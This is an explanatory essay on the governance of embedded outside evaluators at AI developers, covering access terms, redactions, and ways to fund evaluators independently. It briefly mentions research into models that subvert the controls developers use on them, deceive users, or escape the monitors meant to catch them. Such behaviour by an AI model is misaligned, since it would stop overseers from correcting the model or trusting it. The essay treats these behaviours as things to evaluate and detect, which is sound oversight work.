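| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Unspecified | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unspecified |
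| Right to say that something was redacted | Yes, and to question the redaction | Yes, and to explain its effect on the conclusions | Unspecified | Yes, if it meaningfully affected the conclusions | Unspecified |
| Payment to the evaluator | None | Unspecified | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing power | Unspecified |

METR's access at Anthropic is by far the broadest. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's six-person team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The article says Anthropic can redact material from METR's reports, including customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters describes these three categories as off limits, which would mean METR can't see them at all. The difference matters if a risk comes from a model's architecture,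 because METR could warn readers about a redaction but not about something it had never seen.

Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that depend on the company financially or operationally. Yet METR's team needs Anthropic's laptops, offices and internal systems for this particular job, and it's hard to see how any embedded evaluator could avoid such dependence. Perhaps the best an embedded evaluator can do is keep enough other work that it could afford to leave.

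Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the work into four questions about whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

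OpenAI makes that judgement about documents Apollo hasn't seen. If Apollo asks for ten sets of training records and receives seven, it can report that three are missing, but it may not be able to tell whether they contain trade secrets or evidence of subversion. Because Apollo has the right to explain such limits, OpenAI at least can't present the seven as the full record.

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish results about such models, which could hide its most important result. For example, if an internal model deceived users in 8% of tests and a released model did so in 2%, the public report could include only the 2% figure. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's management couldn't withhold the internal model's results from the committee. Transluce will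 also tell the public which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments at OpenAI, but in the first phase it will examine only one training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than METR's published proposal. METR is also due to test the monitoring systems meant to catch misbehaving models, but the agreement on this is still preliminary, according to the OpenAI announcement that thezvi quotes.

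Goodfire's role looks more like technical support than outside scrutiny. Its researchers will use their own software to study models during training, help OpenAI find faults and suggest improvements. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The work could make models safer, but the public has little reason to treat it as an independent check. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

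### What readers lose to redactions

From 12 August to 29 October, METR did another project at Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The project shows how much a company can remove from a report without changing its conclusions. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain.

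Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. According to its own summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

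Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He also said the information was commercially sensitive. Both reasons may be sincere, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and readers can't tell whether it removed a given passage for safety or for business reasons.

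The redactions matter most for the conclusion METR was least sure of. METR reported no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but said its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times and it had no confidence in the conclusion. Another expert might have read the same evidence differently, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted this part of the analysis.

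Private access still allowed METR to correct the public record. METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Someone with only the public report could not have established this. METR had a team working inside the company when it published this criticism, so the prospect of future access did not prevent it from doing so.

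METR has worked under tighter company control before. When it assessed four companies' internal models in early 2026, it wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of the Anthropic report. An evaluator with both versions can judge whether the redactions mislead readers, even if it can't reveal what was cut.

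Companies also have to consider whether evaluators can keep secrets safe. In August 2026, METR disclosed two notable security incidents from that year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. The theft shows that people are trying to break into evaluators' systems, but not that METR would lose confidential data, since public models aren't secret. It is a stronger reason to have evaluators work on company laptops and in company offices than to limit what they may see there.

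### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

When Sam Altman matched Anthropic's commitment on 12 September, he promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics said the November terms fell well short of this. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

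That rule could discourage the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. An engineer who thinks a manager ignored a safety problem may not want the company to know about the conversation. Approved employees may be well informed and honest, but knowing that the company approved them might make them reluctant to criticize it.

Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee, was the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the programme's terms contradicted Altman's pledge and treated the evaluators as contractors hired for specific tasks, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*. Thezvi welcomed the programme and OpenAI's choice of evaluators but agreed that it didn't meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House accord, which sets a lower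 standard, and hadn't mentioned Altman's pledge.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask the company for formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these resources can include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

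This access is more than most outside evaluators have had, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the four assessors, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The lack of a standard is a weak excuse, because Altman didn't make his pledge conditional on one, and Anthropic had given METR employee-like access a month earlier. OpenAI could reasonably have said it wanted to start with short pilots and expand them if they went well. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although the details aren't final.

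In early December, researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive report would be awkward for both sides. OpenAI could truthfully say that outsiders had spent four months in the company without proving that its models subvert their controls, and many readers would find this reassuring. Apollo would have to explain prominently that it had been unable to rule out subversion.

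### How the terms compare with the open letter

The September open letter on embedded evaluators sets a standard that neither company has fully met. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed it by October, according to Jefferson Public Radio; another count, apparently earlier, was more than 100. The signatories ask companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as their own safety employees. They also want evaluators to have full editorial control, and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.

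METR has employee-like access at Anthropic, which comes closest to the access an independent evaluator needs. But METR is the only evaluator in Anthropic's highest access tier, so no other evaluator can currently check its conclusions using the same evidence. Accenture is due to get employee-like access too, but it has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on some redactions, so METR doesn't have full editorial control.

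OpenAI has given each of its four evaluators a different subject, which makes disagreement less likely to surface. If Transluce overlooked a flaw in OpenAI's tests, METR might never open the relevant files. Two groups with the same records could catch each other's mistakes, but they would cover less.

Even if the companies met every condition in the letter, they could still choose their evaluators. Anthropic compares its approach to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But the law gives bank examiners their access, so a bank can't send them away after a bad report. METR's risk of losing access after such a report depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

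California may move closer to the banking model. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend, by November, whether the state should require developers of the most powerful AI systems to embed evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reports. A legal right of entry would protect evaluators who write harsh reports, but it could also make companies less cooperative, and evaluators would still need employees willing to explain what they know. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

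## Payment that the assessed company does not control

A legal right of entry would get evaluators into an AI company, but someone would still have to pay them. Four tests help show whether the source of the money could affect their findings:

1. Choice: can the payer choose the evaluator?
2. Budget: can the payer cut the money after a bad finding?
3. Result: does the evaluator earn more from one finding than from another?
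4. Survival: does the work continue if one payer leaves?

Ideally, the first three answers are no and the fourth is yes. The result test allows bonuses for accuracy like those in the Gujarat experiment, because an auditor could earn one by reporting either clean or dirty air.

Accenture's work for Anthropic fails the choice and budget tests, since Anthropic picked the firm and can decline to renew the agreement. METR does better because donors pay for its work and Anthropic can't reduce their gifts. But Anthropic still chose to give METR access, so even ideal funding must be paired with rules on access.

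### A compulsory pooled fund

A pooled fund collects money from several payers and gives it to evaluators through a body that the payers don't control. Kalkar and colleagues set out a detailed design for one in November 2026.

One proposal starts with a law requiring AI companies to pay for assessment. It draws on a 1983 economic argument that people who do something risky usually know most about the risk but may spend too little on understanding or reducing it. The fee would depend on how many model families a company has, how much it changes them and how hard they are to assess, with a sliding scale for smaller firms. Companies would pay in advance, so they could not withhold payment after seeing a draft report.

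A fund administrator would collect the fees, assign evaluators and pay them. A different body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and check the quality of their work. Kalkar and colleagues would house the administrator within that body for efficiency but give it separate governance, with no role for AI companies or evaluators. A publicly accountable authority would approve the administrator's budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check its accounts each year. The administrator wouldn't see the evaluators' findings, which would make it harder to reward evaluators for findings it liked.

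The administrator would divide the money between five accounts:

| Account | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | Evaluations and later monitoring |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, second opinions and responses to incidents |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Reusable methods, training, tests of evaluators' skill and better ways to share information |
| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across many evaluations |
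| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, appeals and financial audits |

The reserve is useful when a finding is disputed. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat test, so evaluators would know that someone else might check their work.

The administrator would ask qualified evaluators for a plan and a price for each evaluation. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would oversee the choice, and members with a conflict of interest would step aside. The committee would compare prices only among bids with adequate methods, security and staff. For example, if three evaluators bid $300,000, $450,000 and $500,000 to test a model's knowledge of biology, but the lowest bidder had no biologist, the committee would compare only the other two bids. It could also rotate the work among qualified evaluators. The company could object that an evaluator had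 a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't ask for a different one just because it expected a more favorable report.

The evaluator would receive its money in stages. A $450,000 contract might pay $150,000 when it finished collecting data, another $150,000 when it delivered evidence that others could inspect, and the rest when it submitted its final assessment. It would get the last payment whether it judged the system safe or dangerous, as long as qualified staff had done the work and followed the plan or justified any changes. Kalkar and colleagues also rule out paying evaluators more for finding more failures, which could encourage them to report trivial ones.

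This passes the result test, but an evaluator could still follow a poor plan faithfully and collect the full fee. Kalkar and colleagues rely on later reviews to catch this. The oversight body would review a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints. It could make an evaluator redo unsupported work at its own expense, and the review results would affect the evaluator's chances of winning future contracts. Careful evaluators would earn more over time, though the reward would come later than Gujarat's accuracy bonus.

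The plan also covers companies that pay the fee but withhold information. An evaluator could report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so a company couldn't pass by refusing to hand over its records. An arbitration authority would settle disputes about access.

### Shared tools and guidance

The account for shared methods could pay for open tools that no single user has enough reason to build. Because the law would already have collected everyone's share, no user could avoid contributing by waiting for others to pay. If the fund received $100 million a year and put 10% into this account, a $2 million evaluation tool like the one in the earlier example would use a fifth of the account's annual budget.

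Maintenance would cost much less. At the rate the UK institute paid Arcadia Impact to maintain Inspect's ready-made tests, the three full-time staff Arcadia wanted would cost about £530,000 a year. That is roughly $700,000 (at $1.33 to the pound), or 7% of the $10 million account.

The same account could pay experts to write and update guidance that evaluators need whichever company they assess, such as instructions for isolating a hacking test from the internet. It could also pay for translating the guidance or training new evaluators.

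Kalkar and colleagues propose time-limited grants from this account, which suit building a new test better than maintaining an old one. A fund could set aside part of the account for renewable maintenance contracts to avoid repeating the short-term support that Adan and colleagues criticise.

The results would be available "on equal terms", but not necessarily for free. A $20,000 licence would be equally available to OpenAI and a university group, but the university group might not be able to afford it. The fund could require an open licence like Inspect's, with exceptions for hidden test questions and instructions that would help criminals.

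### A voluntary fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, Tech Policy Press, 2025) proposes a fund that could start without a law. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first companies together and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, as in the compulsory plan.

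Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a leading company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, which they say is similar to the average audit fee for large US companies in the S&P 500.

Capital spending has grown since then. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $725 billion that year. If all of it counted, their contributions would total about $360 million. But an AI developer that rents its computers from Amazon may have little capital spending, so under this formula Amazon could owe a large contribution and the developer almost nothing.

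The plan has two protections that would also suit a compulsory fund. Assessors would have to move to another company after a set period, which would limit their attachment to any one company. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The plan's main weakness is that a company could stop contributing after a bad report, even though it would not choose its assessor. If five companies each gave $20 million and one left, the fund would lose a fifth of its money, and the other four might question paying for reports that publish their faults. The plan could still be a useful start, because the fund's managers could learn how to choose assessors while legislators decided whether to make payment compulsory.

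### How much a small levy would raise

Anthropic gave its annual revenue rate in May 2026 as $47 billion. A levy of 0.1% would have raised:

0.001 × $47 billion = $47 million a year

In August, Reuters cited a source who said the rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that revenue rate, the same levy would raise $65 million a year from Anthropic alone. A revenue rate projects recent sales over a full year, so a levy on the previous year's actual revenue would raise less while the company was growing quickly.

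That $65 million is more than four times the roughly $15 million that METR said it could use in 2026. It is slightly less than the $71 million that donors have since promised METR, but a levy would bring in money every year, whereas donors would have to promise more when the $71 million ran out. Anthropic's levy would also cover about three-quarters of the annual funding of the UK's AI Security Institute, which is £66 million, or about $88 million, according to Brundage and colleagues.

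The levy would also be about a third of what Anthropic expects to invest each year in its work with Accenture, so a leading developer could probably afford a fund this size.

Spending the money well could be harder than raising it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety assessment. At an assumed cost of $400,000 per person, $65 million would pay for about 160 people. A fund that tried to hire that many in its first year would mostly take them from existing evaluators, so it might need to spend heavily on training first.

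A levy on revenue would also miss a company that spent $1 billion developing a dangerous model but hadn't started selling it. Fees based on workload, like those in the compulsory plan, would avoid this problem but give companies a reason to describe major changes as minor. A fund could charge a small levy on revenue to pay for shared tools, and a separate fee for each assessment.

### Existing models

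Kalkar and colleagues take ideas from several institutions outside AI. The table applies the four tests to five of them.

| Model | Can the payer choose the reviewer? | Can it cut the budget after a bad finding? | Does one result pay more? | Does the work survive if a payer leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US audit regulator (PCAOB) | No | No | No | Yes, it has thousands of payers |
| FDA drug-review fees | No | Not alone, but the industry negotiates the terms | No | Yes |
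| UK skilled-person reviews | Sometimes, with the regulator's approval | No, because the review is compulsory | Not directly | Each review has one payer |
| Health Effects Institute | No | Yes, by giving less in future | No | Only in part |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta helped choose the first members | Not money already in the trust | No | No, it has one payer |

#### PCAOB

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Public companies and securities brokers have to pay for it, and can face legal action if they don't. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget.

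The funding for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) covers oversight of auditors, but not the audits themselves. Each public company still chooses and pays its own auditor. A similar body for AI would improve checks on evaluators, but AI companies would still choose their own evaluators unless that body also assigned the evaluations.

The PCAOB also had a serious leak. The accounting firm KPMG hired some of the PCAOB's staff and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG employees used the lists to review and improve the paperwork for those audits in advance, and in 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. An AI fund would face a similar risk if an evaluator hired someone who knew which of the evaluator's reports were due for a check.

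#### FDA

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. The companies can't choose their reviewers, and they pay the same fee whether the FDA approves or rejects a drug. But they run their own clinical trials, and the FDA mainly reviews the results. An AI fund based on this system would pay evaluators to check a developer's tests, which takes less time than testing the AI model independently but could miss problems the developer didn't look for.

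Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA first negotiates the terms with the industry, including targets for how quickly it reviews applications. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their main conclusion. Even if no payer can influence a particular decision, payers as a group can affect how much time reviewers have.

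#### Skilled-person reviews

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The FCA either appoints the expert or approves the firm's choice, and the firm pays in both cases. This is useful when something has already gone wrong, because the regulator can start work without a standing fund. A similar power could have given the investigators of the Hugging Face attack more than the six days OpenAI allowed.

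The reviewer may still want other work from banks, and the regulator may not publish the report. The consultancy Promontory reviewed how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses and gave the FCA its final report in September 2016. The FCA published only a summary the following year. The full report later leaked, and Parliament's Treasury Committee released it in February 2018. The affected business owners had to wait more than a year to read the findings.

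#### Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute studies the health effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers worldwide. One committee oversees the research, and a second committee, independent of the first and of the sponsors, reviews the results. Because the sponsors often want different answers, each has a reason to object if the other seems to be influencing the work.

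In 1997, the institute began reanalysing two influential studies that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. In 2000, it largely confirmed their findings. Three years was reasonable for a large medical study, but Kalkar and colleagues note that leading AI developers average about two months between model releases. At that rate, a developer could release about 18 models in three years.

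The reanalysis didn't end the dispute. In 2018 the EPA proposed limiting its use of studies with confidential data, which could have excluded the two studies the institute had checked. Shared funding can make a finding more credible, but a sponsor can still ignore it. Contributions are also voluntary, so the institute could lose much of its income if the EPA stopped contributing.

#### Oversight Board

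Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, so it can't take the money back after a decision it dislikes. The trust employs the board members, and trustees must agree before a member's contract ends early.

The Oversight Board depends on Meta for more money when its trust runs low. Meta has added to the trust several times, most recently in May 2026, but could refuse next time. A trust that receives all its money at the start protects the staff it pays, but that protection weakens as the balance falls.

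Funding from a trust didn't guarantee the Oversight Board access to information. When Facebook, as Meta was then called, asked the board to review its suspension of Donald Trump, it didn't mention a system that gave prominent users special treatment. The board said in October 2021 that the company hadn't been fully forthcoming about it. An AI evaluator funded through a trust could have the same problem if the company still decided which records to share.

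### Payment by insurers

The history of industrial inspection gives some support to using insurers. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. Because the association would have to pay for an explosion, it had a financial reason to want its inspectors to find defects. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection organisations to this association.

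Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention as payers because they have a financial reason to measure risk accurately. An insurer can choose the evaluator, but this is less worrying when the insurer would lose money if a pass were misleading. But it still has to attract customers, and might choose a quick or lenient evaluator if careful ones drove AI companies to its competitors.

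An insurer's financial interest in safety is limited to the losses its policy covers. If an AI system had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, but the policy paid at most $100 million, the insurer's expected loss would be $1 million. An evaluation that halved the risk would save the insurer an expected $500,000 and society an expected $50 million. If the evaluation cost $1 million, an insurer that considered only its own losses would not pay for it.

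Insurers would have less reason to investigate a developer if courts couldn't hold it liable, because it would need less insurance. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no financial reason to pay someone to measure it.

### Payment by customers

Businesses that use AI could pay for evaluations through their purchase contracts. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) recommends that funders make independent evaluation a condition of grants, loans and purchases, and include its cost in the AI system's budget. For example, a hospital group that spent $10 million on an AI system might set aside $200,000 (2%) to test it in its own wards before and after introducing it.

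If a model's customers pay for its evaluation, the work could continue if one stopped paying, because there are many possible customers. They also know where they plan to use the model, which matters because a system that is safe for drafting emails may be unsafe for choosing a drug dose. But a single hospital rarely has the power to demand an unreleased model or its developer's training records, so customers can pay for tests of finished products more easily than for tests that could delay a release.

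Hospitals also have reason to pay too little for evaluations, because each would prefer to wait for another's report, especially if they all used the same model. A group of hospitals could share the cost, but that would create a small pooled fund, and someone would have to collect the money and choose the evaluator.

A hospital that has already bought a system may prefer a favorable report, like the bond investors who benefited from generous ratings. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* recommends writing a right to publish into the contract before anyone knows what the report will say. A buyer that refused would at least reveal its position before the evaluator began work.

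### Payment from taxes

Tax money is a good way to fund open tools and incident databases, because the public benefits from them and no AI company can withdraw the money after a bad result. The UK institute's budget of £66 million a year is roughly £1 per UK resident. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, while Brundage and colleagues estimate about 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research.

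A government can still cut the budget, as the US government nearly did with the CVE list. It may also want to promote its AI industry or buy the models under assessment, so its interests can conflict with a frank report. A law that set several years of funding in advance would make sudden cuts harder but couldn't stop a later legislature from reversing it.

Kalkar and colleagues object that taxes make the public pay to check risks that companies create and profit from. This objection is stronger when taxes pay for the assessment of a single developer than when they pay for a tool that thousands of people use. Taxes could cover shared work while companies paid for assessments through a fund. The Health Effects Institute also combines public and private money, but it uses both for the same research.

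Taxes and national levies tend to stay in the country that collects them. A levy on American developers might pay evaluators in California but not in Kenya, where people use the same models in other languages. Adan and colleagues want international bodies to give evaluation institutions in Africa several years of funding, their own computing power and authority over priorities. A country with no large AI developer to charge would depend on such support or its own taxpayers.

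### Objections to a pooled fund

#### The administrator could become the new source of pressure

If a single fund paid for nearly all evaluations, an evaluator that offended the fund's administrator could lose most of its income at once, whereas an evaluator that loses one client today can look for another. A government could also appoint an administrator who preferred evaluators friendly to the companies, and the companies might lobby for such an appointment.

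Kalkar and colleagues would limit this through published rules, fixed terms, appeals and outside audits, and by separating payment from licensing. These measures would help, but the administrator would still have a lot of discretion in comparing bids. Donors could add another check by continuing to support some evaluators outside the fund. An evaluator with enough other money to survive for two years could more easily challenge an unfair decision.

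#### It needs a law

Companies can't compel their competitors to contribute, and an American law seems unlikely soon. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza dell'AI* reports that Donald Trump has repeatedly ruled out legislation on AI.

Companies could meanwhile make voluntary payments harder to withdraw. Anthropic, for example, could put five years of contributions into an irrevocable trust. At 0.1% of $65 billion in annualized revenue, that would be $325 million. Anthropic could not then cut the budget after a bad report in the second year. If several companies paid into the trust, it could also survive one company's refusal to renew. But a company that expected bad findings could decline to join, and only a law could prevent that.

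#### It could be slow

If the committee took three weeks to collect bids, two to compare them and two to agree a contract, testing would begin after seven weeks, which is almost as long as the average gap between model releases. Companies would complain about delays, and legislators might respond by cutting the time for tests.

The committee could avoid most of the wait by choosing evaluators in advance. For example, it could assign two evaluators to a company for a year and agree on their daily rates in January, so they could start when a model was ready in June. It could use the protected reserve in the same way for urgent investigations. Evaluators would still need to adjust their plans after seeing the model, which Kalkar and colleagues allow if the changes are documented.

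#### It could favour established organisations

Koivula and Tlaie would require assessors to show a track record, which a new group can't have. Secure offices and detailed bids also cost money. The same few evaluators could therefore keep winning contracts and use the income to prepare better bids.

Kalkar and colleagues propose grants for new entrants, rotation among qualified evaluators and simpler quality procedures for small evaluators. Several groups could bid together, with one responsible for the result. A new evaluator could begin by repeating part of an established evaluator's test, so the fund could compare their work before assigning the new evaluator a full assessment. These measures would make evaluation somewhat slower and less efficient, but reliance on two or three evaluators would make their shared mistakes harder to detect.

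Fees could also favour large AI developers, just as the price of a paid assessment can. A sliding scale would reduce this problem, and textile brands already use one to pay for workplace safety under the International Accord. But a sliding scale would make the fund rely more on a few big companies, so the fund would need a reserve in case one went bankrupt or disputed its bill.

### Which companies support pooling

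Anthropic appears to be the only leading AI developer that has clearly endorsed pooled funding. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, it called for funding mechanisms to keep evaluators free from conflicts of interest, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. In announcing its partnership with Accenture, Anthropic expressed a preference for pooled or state funding, which The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces to the framework.

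Anthropic's draft US bill is weaker. Punto Informatico reports that the bill would let an AI company pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. The company would still control the budget. Congress could add a pooled fund later, so the bill doesn't contradict Anthropic's long-term position, but it would let the arrangement that Anthropic describes as temporary continue indefinitely.

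Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times. A pooled fund could address his concern if it paid many evaluators, but could make it worse if one administrator made most of the decisions. The White House accord encourages companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators but leaves open how to fund them, according to the CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva.

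No compulsory pooled fund for AI evaluation appeared to exist as of early December 2026. Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November that many of the institutions their plan needs, including the fund administrator, don't exist or have no mandate for this work.

The nearest equivalent is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started through the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 with several philanthropic donors. It began with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit unconnected with Meridian Labs, ran the fund at first, but the Forum now runs it. The companies' own industry body therefore administers the money. It awards research grants and does not use the money to assign evaluators to the companies' models.

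## Keeping standard-writing apart from assessment

A pooled fund could stop a company from choosing a lenient evaluator, but it wouldn't help much if evaluators had written lenient rules for everyone. Whoever writes a standard can affect hundreds of assessments without taking part in any of them. Evaluators are obvious candidates to write standards because they know the work, but they may also gain or lose business depending on how the standards are worded.

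### How a clause can favour its author

Suppose a firm that sells simulated computer networks helps write a standard for testing models' hacking abilities. It could propose that "testers shall use" its own networks, which would force every rival to become its customer or leave the market. A neutral clause would describe what the network needs, such as at least 20 machines, working defences and no internet connection, so that any firm could build one.

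A clause can also make starting up too expensive for new evaluators. A requirement to keep a guarded facility open at all times, for example, might cost each evaluator $500,000 a year. That would add $25,000 to the cost of each assessment for an established firm that did 20 a year, and $250,000 for a new firm that did two. Some work needs this protection against theft, but testing whether a public chatbot gives bad medical advice doesn't. A fairer clause would tie the level of security to the material the evaluator holds.

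A firm that sells only automated tests might write into a standard that "a safety assessment consists of at least 1,000 automated prompts and a report of the failure rate". Its existing product would comply immediately. The clause leaves out staff interviews and long tasks in which a model uses tools, and the firm would have to hire people to do either. Readers could easily miss the problem because requiring automated prompts is reasonable.

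An evaluator that wants to keep its clients could propose a rule giving developers 90 days to fix a fault before the evaluator reports it. Security researchers often accept a similar delay, so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before its owner fixes it. But leading AI developers release a new model about every two months, so the developer might have replaced the faulty model before the fault was reported.

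All of these clauses have a respectable purpose, and their wording alone wouldn't prove bad intent. A committee can learn more by asking which firms already meet a requirement, and whether another wording would protect the public equally well without favouring those firms.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) wrote standards and tested products against them for more than a century. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who wanted to know which electrical products were dangerous. UL's engineers used what they learned from failures in the laboratory to write safety standards. Manufacturers then paid UL to certify their products.

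By 2022 UL had split into three organisations. UL Research Institutes is a nonprofit whose Digital Safety Research Institute supports the AI Incident Database. UL Standards & Engagement, another nonprofit, publishes the standards. UL Solutions is a company that tests and certifies products.

The split put standard-writing and testing in separate organizations, but the standards body, UL Standards & Engagement, still owns most of the testing company, UL Solutions. It raised more than $900 million by selling some of its shares when UL Solutions went public in April 2024. The standards body therefore gains when the testing company has more business. If a new clause in a standard required manufacturers to retest 10,000 products at $5,000 each, and UL Solutions did 40% of the tests, UL Solutions would collect $20 million.

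Competition limits this advantage. The US workplace safety regulator recognises other laboratories that can certify products against UL's standards, so manufacturers can use them instead of UL. UL's standards committees also include people from outside UL. Under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), no single interest group can normally hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards.

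### MLCommons and AILuminate

MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and its members include AI developers and chipmakers. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Academics and civil society groups helped develop it, along with staff from companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft. MLCommons also runs the official tests and publishes the grades, so some developers helped design the benchmark used to grade their own models.

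It matters who sits on the committee because its choice of reference system affects every grade except the top one, which a model earns if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules. A "good" model has between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference, and a "very good" one has less than half as many. A model that breaks the rules in 3% of its answers would be "good" if the reference had a 4% rate, but "very good" if the committee had chosen a reference with an 8% rate.

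There is no sign that MLCommons chose its reference to make anyone's models look good, and no model received the top grade in the first published results. MLCommons keeps about half of its 24,000 prompts hidden, which makes it harder for members to train their models on the test. What the benchmark covers may matter more than its reference. The first version covered single exchanges between a user and a chatbot, so a company could advertise a good grade for a model that behaved badly when it worked on its own for an hour.

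### The AI Underwriting Company

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents used by businesses, and arranges insurance for companies that meet it. The standard covers subjects such as security, privacy and reliability, and is free to read. Outside auditors check companies against it. One of them, Schellman, certified Anthropic's management system.

Like other insurers, AIUC has a financial reason to be strict, but it also needs customers. If a strict rule drove away half the applicants and prevented only rare claims, AIUC might earn more by relaxing it.

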